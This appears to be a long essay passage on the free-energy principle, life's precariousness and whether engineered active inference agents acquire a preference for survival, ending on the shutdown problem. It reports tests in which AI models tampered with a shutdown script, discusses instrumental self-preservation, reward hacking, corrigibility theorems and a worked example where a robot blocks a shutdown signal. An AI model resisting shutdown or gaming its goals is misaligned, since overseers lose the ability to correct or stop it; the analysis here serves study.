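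A candle flame is precarious because it goes out unless its heat keeps melting wax, but it doesn't make its own wick. The cleaning robot has many constraints, such as its motors and wheels, but a factory made all of them. It can recharge itself but can't replace a worn brush.

### Nave's argument from instability

The philosopher Kathryn Nave has written a book-length argument against the free-energy principle, based on the instability of living things. She began it in her doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022), which examined how defenders of the principle come to describe life in terms of probability. They first analyse an organism's existence as the stability of certain essential variables, such as body temperature, and of the relations between them. They then redescribe this stability in terms of probability, so that staying alive means avoiding improbable states.

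Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025) describes the principle's central move as turning the drive for self-preservation into a single requirement, that a living system keep exhibiting the same "most likely" pattern of activity. The summary of New Books Network's interview *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"* (April 2026) explains that this places the principle in the tradition of cybernetics. Cyberneticists explained purposive behaviour in both guided missiles and animals as feedback control, in which a system detects a disturbance and corrects for it.

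Nave objects that organisms are inherently unstable and produce themselves through metabolism. A missile is complete before its guidance system starts to work, and if the guidance fails, the missile flies off course, but the failure doesn't make it fall apart. An animal has to keep producing its own body, and the control that a cyberneticist studies in it is part of the activity that keeps it in existence. On this argument, the principle suits a stable machine better than an organism, because engineers can specify the machine's normal pattern once and its parts will last whether or not it keeps to that pattern.

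She explains her proposed alternative, closure of constraints, in The Transmitter's *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?* With this approach, researchers would first study how a living system's parts produce one another, and only then which of its variables stay constant.

Nave's premise about instability is correct, but it doesn't refute the principle by itself. The number of enzymes in the cell stays near 1,000 although every copy soon breaks down, so unstable material can have a stable pattern. The premise does show that the density leaves out who or what does the rebuilding.

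To refute the claim that survival means keeping to the most likely pattern, Nave also needs cases in which an organism survives by changing its pattern, and these are common. Someone who loses their sight at forty may learn to read by touch and find their way with a cane. A probability density estimated from their first forty years would have given both a very low probability. A defender can answer that the person's temperature and blood sugar stayed in the usual range throughout. On this answer, the principle still describes bodily regulation, but it no longer covers most of the person's behaviour, which it was also supposed to explain.

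### Whether an organism has a steady state

In "Non-equilibrium thermodynamics and the free energy principle in biology" (2021), Matteo Colombo and Patricia Palacios concluded that building models on the principle worsens a trade-off between generality and realism, because the principle's physical assumptions don't match the properties of real organisms.

Heart rate illustrates the mismatch. A newborn's heart beats about 130 times a minute at rest, and an adult's about 70. Under a bell curve that fits the adult, with a standard deviation of 8, the newborn's rate has an excess surprisal of 28 nats, even though both rates are healthy and may belong to the same person at different ages. A steady state may be a good approximation over an afternoon, but over eighty years it would mix rates that are normal at different ages.

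Enactivists think the conflict is more than a matter of poor approximation. They hold that living things are historical, meaning that the variables and rules that govern them change over a lifetime. Their concept of adaptivity includes this idea. Adaptivity is an organism's capacity to regulate itself and its dealings with its surroundings so that it turns away from courses that would end in death. A hiker who turns back when half her water is gone is adaptive in this sense. According to enactivists, such an act changes the rules by which the organism's state was developing, whereas a steady state requires fixed rules.

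This argument proves less than its proponents claim, because one can often treat a changing rule as another variable. For example, a fever raises the body's target temperature, but the target later comes back down, so the target and the actual temperature could together have a steady probability density over many fevers.

Changes that never reverse are harder to fit into a steady state, because the probability flowing into any condition must equal the probability flowing out of it. If someone learns to drive at twenty and never forgets, the only steady state for that person gives being a non-driver a probability of zero, which is false of their first twenty years. A country can have a steady proportion of drivers, because new people are born as others die, but that steady state describes the country and not any one person in it.

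Some defenders propose treating the whole life cycle as one long characteristic pattern, in which a person moves between shorter steady states. Enactivists reply that a steady distribution would also have to cover the transitions between those states, which would make every activity part of a routine. They allow that a future version of the principle might require only local steady states, but its defenders would then have to explain what happens during the transitions, when nothing guarantees that free energy falls.

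Another question is whether anyone could list an organism's variables in advance. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) argue in *What Drives the Brain?* that an organism's disorganisation makes room for reorganisation that nobody could have specified beforehand. The path-based version of the principle needs no steady state, so it has no difficulty with the driver, but it too needs a list of variables. A defender could list the position and velocity of every atom, and then no new kind of variable would ever appear. The list would contain all the facts, but the defender would still need something like closure of constraints to work out which arrangements of atoms are alive.

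### Boundaries and autonomy

Defenders of the principle had claimed common ground with the enactive approach well before Nave's book. In *A tale of two densities*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) argued that "active inference is enactive inference". They objected to treating a generative model as a picture of the world inside the head, and said its role is to guide what the organism does.

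The more detailed reply concerns autonomy. In "The Markov Blankets of Life" (2018), Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues described a living system as a process that conserves its own boundary, which they identified with its Markov blanket. They recognised that many lifeless things have blankets too. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam gradually synchronise, and one can describe each clock as inferring the other's state through the beam's movements. They called this "mere active inference". An autonomous system performs what they called adaptive active inference, which requires a model of the consequences of actions it hasn't yet taken. They added that organisms have blankets within blankets, from the parts of a cell up to the whole body.

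This answers the complaint that the principle treats clocks and animals alike, but it doesn't account for self-production. Self-production requires closure, meaning that a system's parts rebuild one another, while a Markov blanket requires only that some states be statistically independent of others. A system can have either without the other. A pebble's surface may statistically separate its inside from its surroundings, but the pebble doesn't rebuild anything. Ionising radiation can pass through a cell's membrane and damage the DNA directly, so the membrane isn't a perfect blanket, yet the cell may repair the damage and go on producing itself.

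A cell maintains its distinctness inside as well as at its edge. Many bacteria, for example, have an immune system called CRISPR, which helps keep them distinct by cutting up the DNA of viruses that have already entered.

Some defenders have therefore added a requirement to the principle, closure under precarious conditions, which an organism meets and a pebble does not. Others suggest that enactivists should explain why anything has meaning for an organism, while the free-energy principle provides formal models of how it acts. Both proposals are reasonable and leave the mathematics useful. Accepting either one also means conceding the main point of the criticism, since the added requirement is what separates the organism from the pebble.

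### From needing to caring

Even if the principle leaves out precariousness, that doesn't establish that precariousness gives an organism a concern for its survival. Enactivists argue that a living thing's need for food doesn't depend on anybody's purposes. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium would fall apart without some source of energy, whereas a full battery is good for a cleaning robot only because somebody wants clean floors.

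Autopoiesis alone can't explain much of an organism's concern for its survival, because it is all-or-nothing. A cell with food for an hour and a cell with food for a week are both producing themselves, so the definition gives no basis for calling the first worse off. This is one reason enactivists added adaptivity, which requires an organism to respond to danger before self-production fails.

The result is a good account of what an organism needs, but an organism can need something without acting to get it. A sockeye salmon returning to spawn is as precarious as any other fish, yet it stops eating. The bacterium that bursts to release a toxin has closure of constraints until it bursts, and its own molecular machinery kills it. These organisms would be hard to explain if precariousness alone produced a drive to persist.

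A rival account starts from natural selection. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* traces animals' goals to the spread of their genes, which usually requires them to stay alive. This also accounts for exceptions such as the honeybee, which usually dies after stinging a mammal but may protect a colony of relatives that carry many of the same genes. Precariousness explains why a rabbit will die if it does nothing, and natural selection favored the rabbits that acted to stay alive because they left more descendants.

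The two accounts differ on what a machine would need to have concern for its own survival. If concern comes from precariousness, the machine would have to rebuild itself continually. If it comes from selection, a machine with durable parts could acquire a tendency to protect itself, provided that machines with this tendency were copied more often. But selection might not favour that tendency, because people tend to keep and copy the machines that suit them.

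### The rabbit and the shutdown script

Peter Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, applied the argument from precariousness to AI in a 2026 article for The Conversation. According to the Romanian news site Digi24, he was responding to safety tests in which researchers gave AI models simple maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that attempting the next problem would shut down the computing environment. In some runs, the models interfered with the shutdown script and carried on.

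Marshall compares such a model with a rabbit fleeing from a fox, since both act in a way that helps them continue. But even at rest, the rabbit is digesting, repairing its tissues and fighting infection. Its gut lining absorbs food, and every few days the rabbit rebuilds that lining from the food it has absorbed. For Marshall, staying alive consists of this activity, whereas a model that moves or renames a script only gets to finish its task. People and other machines maintain the hardware the model runs on.

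Marshall also rejects a quick appeal to evolution. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had told The Economist that survival is practically the first thing any developing entity learns. Marshall answers that selection works over generations, and no individual rabbit ever received an instruction from it to stay alive. Even if AI systems came to undergo something comparable, that wouldn't show what continued operation means for any one of them.

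Marshall's claim that switching off a machine differs from death needs qualifying, because some living things can also stop and restart. Wood frogs do so every winter, and human embryos have developed into healthy children after decades in liquid nitrogen. Precariousness helps explain these cases. Extreme cold almost stops the chemical reactions that break an embryo down, so the embryo can survive without rebuilding itself. At body temperature, the same pause would soon kill it. A computer needs no such protection, because its memory doesn't depend on continued computing.

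A chatbot whose revenue pays for its upkeep is a harder case for Marshall. Its owners use some of the money its answers bring in to repair the servers, so the chatbot's activity helps to maintain what it runs on. A dairy cow is similar, since the farmer feeds it in return for milk, but the cow turns the feed into new tissue by its own metabolism. When a server breaks down, the company decides whether to replace it and technicians do the work, so if any system in this example rebuilds its own parts, it is the company.

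Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, argues in "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism" (2025) that consciousness may depend on life. A program can run unchanged on many different computers, but nobody can cleanly separate what a nerve cell computes from what it does to keep itself alive. Seth also argues that a brain's most basic predictions are about the state of the body, such as its blood pressure, and that we experience the regulation of that state as emotions. This regulation depends on cells that rebuild themselves. Nave finds the free-energy principle inadequate for explaining living things, but Seth uses it to connect metabolism with the mind.

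Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, takes a stronger position. She imagines that limited resources force a choice between unplugging an AI that begs to continue and unplugging a silent pre-term infant. In her view, conscious experience is fundamental and autopoietic life is its necessary physical sign, so the AI only imitates someone who fears death. Her conclusion follows from this premise, but someone who thinks the right computation is enough for consciousness has no reason to accept the premise. Seth and Ciaunica are both discussing whether a machine could have experiences, but a machine without any could still stop someone from unplugging it.

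If Nave is right, a program can minimise free energy even though nothing is at stake for it. An engineer could pause the shivering agent for a year while it was deciding whether to put on a coat. When the program resumed, it would still choose the coat with probability 0.65, and its simulated body would be no colder. If the engineer relabelled "shivering" as "dirty floor" and "coat" as "mop", none of the numbers would change.

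In Kirchhoff and colleagues' 2018 account, autonomy depends on how far a system can model the consequences of its actions, so a program that plans far enough ahead might qualify without any metabolism. If autonomy also required precarious closure, the program would be excluded, as the pebble is, unless engineers gave the program a body that it had to keep rebuilding.

None of these accounts requires a system to have a stake in survival before it can resist shutdown, and Marshall himself warns that such resistance could be dangerous even without a desire to survive. It might arise through imitation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* that systems trained to imitate people are likely to acquire their objectives, including staying alive. Such a system would have copied the behaviour of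 creatures that need to eat, though it has no such need.

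## Where an engineered agent's preference for survival could come from

Stuart Russell worried that a machine trained on human behaviour would copy our habit of staying alive. An active inference agent acts on a preference distribution, which could come to favour the agent's own survival without the agent copying anyone. A designer could write survival into the distribution. The agent could build the distribution from a record of its own past. It could have no separate preferences and aim for whatever its model of the world makes typical. Or its body or hardware could need upkeep, which would give it something to lose.

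### Preferences that a designer writes in

A designer can write in a preference for staying alive, just as the shivering agent's designer wrote in one for not shivering. Suppose a designer gives a simulated animal a preference of 0.99 for being fed and 0.01 for starving. If it has two plans, one certain to feed it and the other certain to starve it, and neither would give it any information, it will choose the first 99 times in 100.

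*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate agent of this kind, which has to meet three competing needs from the resources in a small simulated world. At each step it infers which need is most pressing, given the other needs and nearby opportunities. It then plans how to meet that need and handles the others by routine. The model keeps the three needs separate because satisfying one can't make up for neglecting another. An animal that avoided the flames in a burning building but ignored the lack of oxygen would suffocate, even though its "total need" had gone down. Each plan still gets a single score, its expected free energy.

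According to Solms and colleagues, this gives the agent "skin in the game". Their agent moves closer to its own end whenever it wrongly concludes that it has met a need, whereas a language model loses nothing by making something up. But the designers supplied the preference for meeting those needs, and they call the preference distribution pre-programmed. The agent's model contains need levels, preferred ranges for them and degrees of confidence in its plans, but Solms and colleagues don't describe any state in it that represents being dead.

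Solms and colleagues propose an experiment that shows why this matters. Zebrafish return to a place where they have received cocaine, although the drug doesn't feed them. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would likewise keep following a signal that used to precede the satisfaction of a need but no longer does. They report no data from such a test, but a simple calculation shows how this could happen. If a signal has preceded a rise in energy 19 times out of 20, the agent expects the next signal to bring energy with probability 0.95. After 20 more visits without energy, that probability has dropped only to 19 out of 40, or 0.48. During those visits, an agent with a written preference for being fed has gone hungry where it expected food. Solms and colleagues expect the growing need to override the misleading signal eventually, but an agent with a small reserve might run out of energy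 first.

The agent's "body" is also a separate program. It holds the true energy levels, sends the agent a limited set of observations and receives its actions. If the energy level reached zero, an experimenter could restart the program, and Solms and colleagues note that it runs the same way every time.

They cite *Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023), which tests an early version of this design on a foraging task. The agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid where the resources shift with the seasons. It plans by simulating a tree of possible futures: where it might go, what it might see there, what it would then believe and what it would do next. The new algorithm also predicts how each observation would change the agent's model of the world, so the agent can make a detour now to find resources more easily later.

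In early trials, agents using this algorithm survived on average 8.2 per cent longer than agents using its predecessor, and 35 per cent longer than agents using a form of Bayesian reinforcement learning. The two active inference algorithms eventually performed equally well, but the new one reached that level 40 per cent faster. Hodson and colleagues coded in the fixed preference behind this survival, while the information-seeking detours emerged from planning.

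The formal model lists states, observations, actions, the probabilities that connect them and a finite number of steps to look ahead. A modeller could label one of the states "dead", but the algorithm would treat it like any other and might not even evaluate it. To save time, the earlier algorithm drops any branch whose probability is below a threshold, originally 0.16. With that setting, a plan with a one-in-ten risk of starvation would appear as safe as one with no risk.

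Other need-driven agents can also prefer to survive without being good at it. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) describes an agent with an energy target of 0.7. A version that could learn how its actions changed its condition spent 32 per cent of its actions on eating, 33 per cent on playing and 35 per cent on exploring. Over ten simulations of 300 steps each, its energy averaged about 0.78, above the target, but it stayed viable for only 68 per cent of the time. The paper also simulates a stress hormone, which had no effect in this version.

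The agent in *Modeling Sustainable Resource Management using Active Inference* (2024) has to eat without using up its food supply. Its designers gave it strong preferences for being full and for having food left. In one test, the food supply grew by 0.5 units in each step the agent didn't eat and fell by 1 unit in each step it did, so the supply could last only if the agent went two steps without eating for every step it ate. In a ten-step example run with learning, an agent that planned three steps ahead never reached zero satiety or ran out of food. Survival times differed greatly between agents that could learn and agents that couldn't, even though both had the same strong preferences.

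In all these cases the designer named something close to survival, such as being fed, but an agent given only a task may also come to prefer being in working order. Hodson and colleagues describe work by Paul and colleagues in which an agent starts with a single target and learns graded preferences for the states that lead to it. A cleaning robot that learned this way from the target "clean floor" would come to strongly prefer having a charged battery. That preference begins as a means to clean floors, but once it is in the table, the planning program uses it exactly as it would use one the designer had typed in. An engineer could test whether it was still only a means by deleting the original target, letting the robot go on learning, and seeing whether the preference faded.

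### Preferences learned from experience

An agent can also start with no preferences and acquire them by counting. It keeps a count *c* for each kind of outcome, usually starting at 1, adds to the count whenever that outcome occurs, and treats the proportions as its preferences:

$$c_i\leftarrow c_i+\alpha\,n_i,\qquad p_C(i)=\frac{c_i}{\sum_k c_k}$$

Here *nᵢ* is the number of times that outcome *i* has just occurred, and the learning rate *α* sets how much each occurrence adds. *Active inference* introduced the method for cases where designers know too little about a task to specify preferences in advance.

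The cleaning robot works for sixteen hours a day and is off for eight. If it counts each hour as either "running" or "off", its log will contain only hours of running, because it can't record anything while it is off. The designer could correct this by having the robot work out the missing hours from a clock when it restarts.

| Days of experience | Learned preference for "off", from the robot's own log | Surprisal of "off" (nats) | Learned preference for "off", with missing hours filled in | Surprisal of "off" (nats) |
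|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 2.89 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.0062 | 5.09 | 0.33 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.00062 | 7.38 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

With the uncorrected log, the robot's preference against being off grows by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in experience. This preference comes from a gap in the data. No designer intended it, and it doesn't match the robot's real habits, since the robot is off for a third of its existence. It also requires the designer to have included "off" as a category, because a robot that counts only types of floor will acquire preferences only about floors.

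Learned preferences can depend heavily on chance, because an agent that acts on its preferences produces more of the experiences that formed them. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two rooms, each starting with a count of 1, and neither room offers any new information. Under the softmax rule, the probability that it enters a room equals its learned preference for that room. If it happens to enter the left-hand room first, it will choose that room again with probability 2/3, and if it does, the probability rises to 3/4. Its long-run preference for the left-hand room is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1, so two identical agents can end up with opposite preferences.

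Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, tested preference learning with larger agents. They first trained each agent's model of its world, then froze it so that only the preferences could change. One world was a version of FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. The researchers removed the usual reward for reaching the goal and penalty for entering a hole. The agents then learned preferences over 50 episodes, and the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

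When the map stayed the same, agents that learned preferences over states kept to a small part of the ice and became increasingly confident that they preferred it. When the map changed every 20 steps, they explored the most, since they kept encountering new states. When it changed at every step, they stopped exploring and went straight to one of two favourite locations, whatever the map looked like.

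The second world was a small three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles and grey walls. The agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and an agent that started next to a wall tended to stay there. Sajid and colleagues attribute this partly to how quickly the agents accumulated experience of grey walls, and partly to how well their models could predict what they would see. This is very close to the dark-room problem, which Friston answered by appealing to expectations shaped by evolution. An agent that learns its preferences from scratch has no such evolved expectations.

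Sajid and colleagues write in their introduction that animals learn preferences for predictable states, which are necessary for survival. But their agents couldn't starve or break down, so the experiments don't test whether learned preferences help an agent survive. The agents came to prefer whatever was familiar. That preference would protect an agent in a world where the familiar is also safe, but an agent that spent its first week with a nearly flat battery would learn to prefer low charge.

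Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that designers who use this method give up control over what the agent prefers, and they say it would be unsuitable for self-driving cars unless someone supervised the learning. Designers can easily undo a learned preference, though, because it is only a count. When the researchers removed accumulated counts in a further experiment, the agents went back to exploring. An engineer who noticed that a robot had learned a preference against being off could reset the count for that preference.

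### One model for prediction and preference

The agents above keep prediction and preference apart, whereas the free-energy principle uses one model for both. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) take the single-model approach. They start from physical assumptions about how large-scale biological agents interact with the world and show that any behaviour consistent with them minimises risk and ambiguity. They offer this as a way to think about agency that goes beyond maximising reward.

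If the derivation also showed that such agents prefer to survive, it would be the most important of the four routes, because no designer would have to do anything. A small case suggests that it doesn't. When its battery is low, a certain robot goes to the charger nine times in ten and otherwise carries on cleaning. Charging always leaves the battery full, and cleaning always leaves it flat. The robot's typical outcomes are therefore "full" with probability 0.9 and "flat" with probability 0.1. If these probabilities also serve as its preferences, the score of each action *a*, which leads to outcome *oₐ*, is

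$$G(a)=-\ln p(o_a)=-\ln p(a)$$

Charging scores 0.11 and cleaning scores 2.30. The softmax rule turns these scores back into probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the habits we started with. A robot that let its battery go flat nine times in ten would satisfy the same equations and would count as preferring a flat battery. Da Costa and colleagues prove a more general result that covers uncertain outcomes and hidden states, but it too describes how an agent of a given kind behaves without determining which kind it is.

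If an engineer uses a single model for both prediction and preference, an agent can lose a preference by learning about its surroundings. Suppose a robot's model initially gives a power cut a probability of 0.01 on any day. The owner then moves the robot to a building where the power fails every other day, and the robot learns this. If it had a separate preference for uninterrupted power, it would now predict cuts and could prepare for them, for example by charging early. With a single model, the probability of a cut is now 0.5, so a day with a cut and a day without one have the same surprisal, 0.69 nats, and the robot no longer prefers days without cuts.

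A designer can prevent this by making some of the model's expectations hard to change. According to de Vries, a good model avoids unnecessary changes to its prior beliefs, partly because an active inference agent shouldn't forget what has sustained its survival. However, once a designer decides which expectations the robot must never give up, those expectations function as a written preference, and the designer must still choose whether to include survival among them.

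### A body or a chip that needs upkeep

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that could be hurt. They suggested using soft materials with embedded sensors to register cuts, pressure and heat throughout the body. The robot would have to keep its own condition within safe limits, as an animal does. They thought this would give it goals of its own and something like feelings.

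A vulnerable body doesn't by itself give a robot a preference for survival. An electric car's battery wears out faster if it often gets very hot, but the car cools it only because engineers programmed it to. Damage affects what a robot does only if its preferences refer to its body's condition, whether those preferences come from design, learning or selection. A body does give errors lasting physical effects. An experimenter can restart a simulated animal that has starved, but restarting a robot with a torn limb doesn't repair the limb.

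Another proposal concerns hardware. An ordinary computer keeps the program separate from the hardware, so anyone can copy a trained network to another machine and it will work exactly the same way. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described an alternative, which he called mortal computation. A network would learn to use the electrical properties of one chip, including its irregularities. A setting that multiplies a signal by 0.50 on one chip might multiply it by 0.46 on another. Thousands of such discrepancies could make a copied network useless, so what the network had learned would be lost when its chip failed. Hinton accepted this because such chips could use much less energy.

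Alexander Ororbia and Friston developed the idea in *Mortal Computation* (2023). They argue that machines modelled on living things need this kind of hardware, and they use the free-energy principle and Markov blankets to describe how such machines would infer, learn and undergo selection. They offer the framework as a guide for future research.

A mortal chip can't be copied, but that doesn't make it precarious. It might keep its settings for years in a drawer, whereas a cell has to rebuild itself continually. Mortality also doesn't give a chip any tendency to protect itself. A chip that sorts photographs of birds would lose everything it had learned if someone crushed it, but it has no way to act to avoid being crushed and no preference about it.

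McCulloch (2025), in *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition*, makes a bolder claim about an ordinary program. He describes a neural network as a dissipative system, one that keeps its structure only while energy flows through it. He says the network maintains a steady state far from equilibrium by minimising free energy. It adjusts its connections to reduce its errors, adds connections where it estimates they would reduce errors most, and removes those that contribute little. In one experiment, McCulloch deleted 75 per cent of the network's structure, and it partly recovered without outside help, ending with an error 4.7 times its level before the damage.

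Nobody programmed a goal of survival or self-repair into this network, so its recovery emerged, and it resembles a living thing's recovery more than anything the foraging agents do. But the network restores its performance on a task, which McCulloch sets by supplying target outputs. McCulloch interprets the distance between the network's outputs and those targets as an approximation to free energy. The rule that regrows useful connections also removes connections that don't help, so the network doesn't preserve its structure for its own sake.

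McCulloch writes that surprise is an existential threat for such a system. But a network that performs badly keeps running as long as the computer does, and a saved copy remains intact after someone cuts the power. Real dissipative structures, such as flames, don't outlast their energy supply. McCulloch's work also concentrates on perception and leaves planning for later, and he doesn't describe the network as representing its own ending.

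### Giving machines a stake on purpose

Some researchers think designers should deliberately make machines vulnerable to harm. In "Preventing antisocial robots" (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argued that a machine that can model people's feelings but has none of its own might behave like a sociopath. They recommended making the machine vulnerable first and then building empathy on that vulnerability. In "The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care" (2025), Christov-Moore and a different group of colleagues proposed that an agent capable of care must be part of the environment it acts in and must drift towards death unless it works to stay alive.

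Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, makes the case from the physics of hardware. He starts with reward hacking, in which an AI system meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the purpose, such as a cleaning robot that switches off its camera so that it never detects a mess. A natural response is to have the system keep certain quantities within a healthy range instead of maximising a reward. Kiefer sees some merit in this, and remarks that a "paperclip stabilizer" might be less threatening than a paperclip maximizer, the imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips. He also notes that such a goal could lead a system to avoid its own destruction, because it would leave the healthy range before it was destroyed.

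He doesn't think this addresses the underlying problem, though. A digital computer suppresses random fluctuations in its hardware as noise. In living things, according to Kiefer, such fluctuations help to produce action, and an organism can revise even its deepest goals. He concludes that only systems whose thinking is inseparable from their physical activity, as in mortal computation, can really want or value anything. Any other system can only appear to share our values, and he considers it dangerous to trust that appearance. He therefore uses "deep alignment" to mean that a machine is the kind of thing that can have values.

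An obvious objection to Kiefer's argument is that a machine with real interests could have interests that conflict with ours. He acknowledges this concern and replies that we at least know what it means to teach values to something capable of having them, as we do with children. He also denies that agency is essentially a drive to preserve oneself no matter what. He says that preserving one's present form above all else is characteristic of cancer, that life more basically tends towards change, and that a wise agent would not cling to its current form.

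This reply gives little assurance about any particular machine. Kiefer accepts that most of what living things do may serve to maintain their own forms, and that on his account plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. Presumably tigers are too. Deep alignment would allow a machine to share our values or to have strong values that we hate. A planning program that assigns 0.99 to staying in operation will act on that number whether or not it can truly want anything.

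Mortal hardware would change the hazard in two opposing ways. Kiefer points out that an agent tied to its hardware can't grow without limit by sharing what it knows through easily made, perfect copies. For the same reason, it couldn't escape its owners by copying itself elsewhere. But it would also have no backup, so if it valued its own continuation, it would have more to lose from damage to its only chip. Kiefer advises proceeding "very cautiously" in creating complex artificial life.

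There is some experimental evidence on the proposal to build empathy on vulnerability. In "Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality" (2024), Naoto Yoshida and Man used reinforcement learning to train simulated agents to maintain their own well-being. Some agents could observe a partner's condition. For others, the partner's distress directly worsened their own condition. Agents helped one another only in the second arrangement. A stake in survival was therefore not enough to produce care, even when an agent could see that its partner was in trouble.

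This raises the question of whether the agent's own stake is necessary at all. Suppose an agent and its partner are together six units of food short, and the agent decides how to divide the shortage. It bears *x* units and the partner bears the rest. The agent minimises its own discomfort plus its partner's, with a weight *w* on the partner's:

$$x^2+w\,(6-x)^2,\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad x=\frac{6w}{1+w}$$

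With *w* at 0, the agent leaves the whole shortage to its partner. With *w* at 0.5 it takes on two of the six units, and with *w* at 1 it takes on three. If the designer deletes the first term, the agent minimises only its partner's discomfort and takes on all six. In this example the agent helps only because it is concerned for its partner, and its concern for itself just limits how much it helps.

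Christov-Moore and colleagues could answer that an agent with no needs of its own wouldn't understand what hunger is like for others, and so would help badly in situations its designers hadn't foreseen. That may be true of people, but Yoshida and Man compared only agents that had needs of their own, so their experiment can't settle it. A better defence of giving an agent a stake in its own survival is that an agent that always gives away its last unit of food will soon be unable to help anyone. But that is a reason to keep operating for as long as the partner needs help, which doesn't require the agent to value survival for its own sake.

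## Whether active inference agents would resist being shut down

An agent that is trying to get food to its partner has a reason to stay on, even if it places no value on its own survival. If its owner tried to switch it off before the food arrived, the agent could serve its partner better by stopping the owner. Most arguments that capable machines will resist shutdown rely on this kind of reason.

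### Staying on for the sake of something else

Instrumental self-preservation means staying in operation because some other goal requires it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the reasoning. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it gives being unplugged a very low value and adopts the subgoal of staying plugged in. If it expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the owner, and nothing in its chess goal counts against murder. Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot sent for coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

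The argument works for a robot with one goal. But Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, and some, such as respect for what people want, could count in favour of shutting down. Staying on helps the robot fetch coffee, but it doesn't help the robot obey an owner who has just asked it to stop.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to show that most goals favour staying on, at least in situations unlike those in training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. For each goal that makes shutdown the best choice, they constructed another by swapping the value of being off with the value of a state the agent can keep returning to. A sufficiently patient agent with the new goal stays on. There may be many such states and only one way of being off, so few of the possible goals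 favour shutdown. Thorstad replies that what a system learns in real training carries over to new situations. For example, a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one.

An agent can also end up preserving itself because it treats a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose owner wants it to shut itself down. Every step towards shutdown is useful, but if the agent comes to treat those steps as rewarding in themselves, it can stay on to keep taking them. For example, a robot that had learned to value walking to its off switch might keep walking back and forth near the switch instead of pressing it. Active inference agents that learn graded preferences for the states leading to a target could make the same mistake.

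### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It also tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' control as it develops. Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would produce this behaviour and concluded that nobody had yet shown that any proposal met all the requirements.

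In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thornley (2024) works on the narrower problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The competence requirement rules out a machine that does nothing. He calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when people want it to. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is shutdownable because it doesn't know that people can shut it down and has no way to stop them. A more capable agent might know about its off switch and be able to disable it.

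Thornley proves three theorems about such agents. One shows that, under fairly mild conditions, an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the futures in which the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers the futures in which someone presses it. The conditions include that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't object to interfering with the button as such.

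Another theorem suggests that useful agents will usually prefer either a shorter life or a longer one. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. That gives 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. If the agent can compare every pair consistently, it can be indifferent in at most six of them and must have a preference in at least 30. The remaining theorem concerns patience. An agent that will give up something now for a larger gain later will also, in some cases, give up something now to control the button later, and more patient agents will give up more.

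Thorstad replies that Thornley's result describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it for anything. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, either because it cares about following requests or because it takes the request as evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to give reasons for thinking agents won't be like this, though he doesn't prove that they will be.

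### One press and three sets of preferences

An active inference agent's preferences are specified explicitly, so we can calculate what it would do. Suppose someone presses a robot's shutdown button while it is working on a task. Complying leads to the outcome "off", while blocking the signal leads to "done" with probability 0.9 or "not done" with probability 0.1. The robot's observations reveal exactly which outcome occurred, so ambiguity is zero and each plan's expected free energy equals its risk. We set precision, the number that multiplies the plans' scores before the softmax step, to 1.

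The designer first gives the robot preferences of 0.90 for done, 0.09 for not done and 0.01 for off. The scores are

$$G(\text{comply})=\ln\frac{1}{0.01}=4.61,\qquad G(\text{block})=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.9}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.09}=0.01$$

Lower is better, and the robot blocks the signal with probability 0.99. The designer needn't have intended this. They could have chosen these numbers just by thinking that a robot doing its job properly is hardly ever off.

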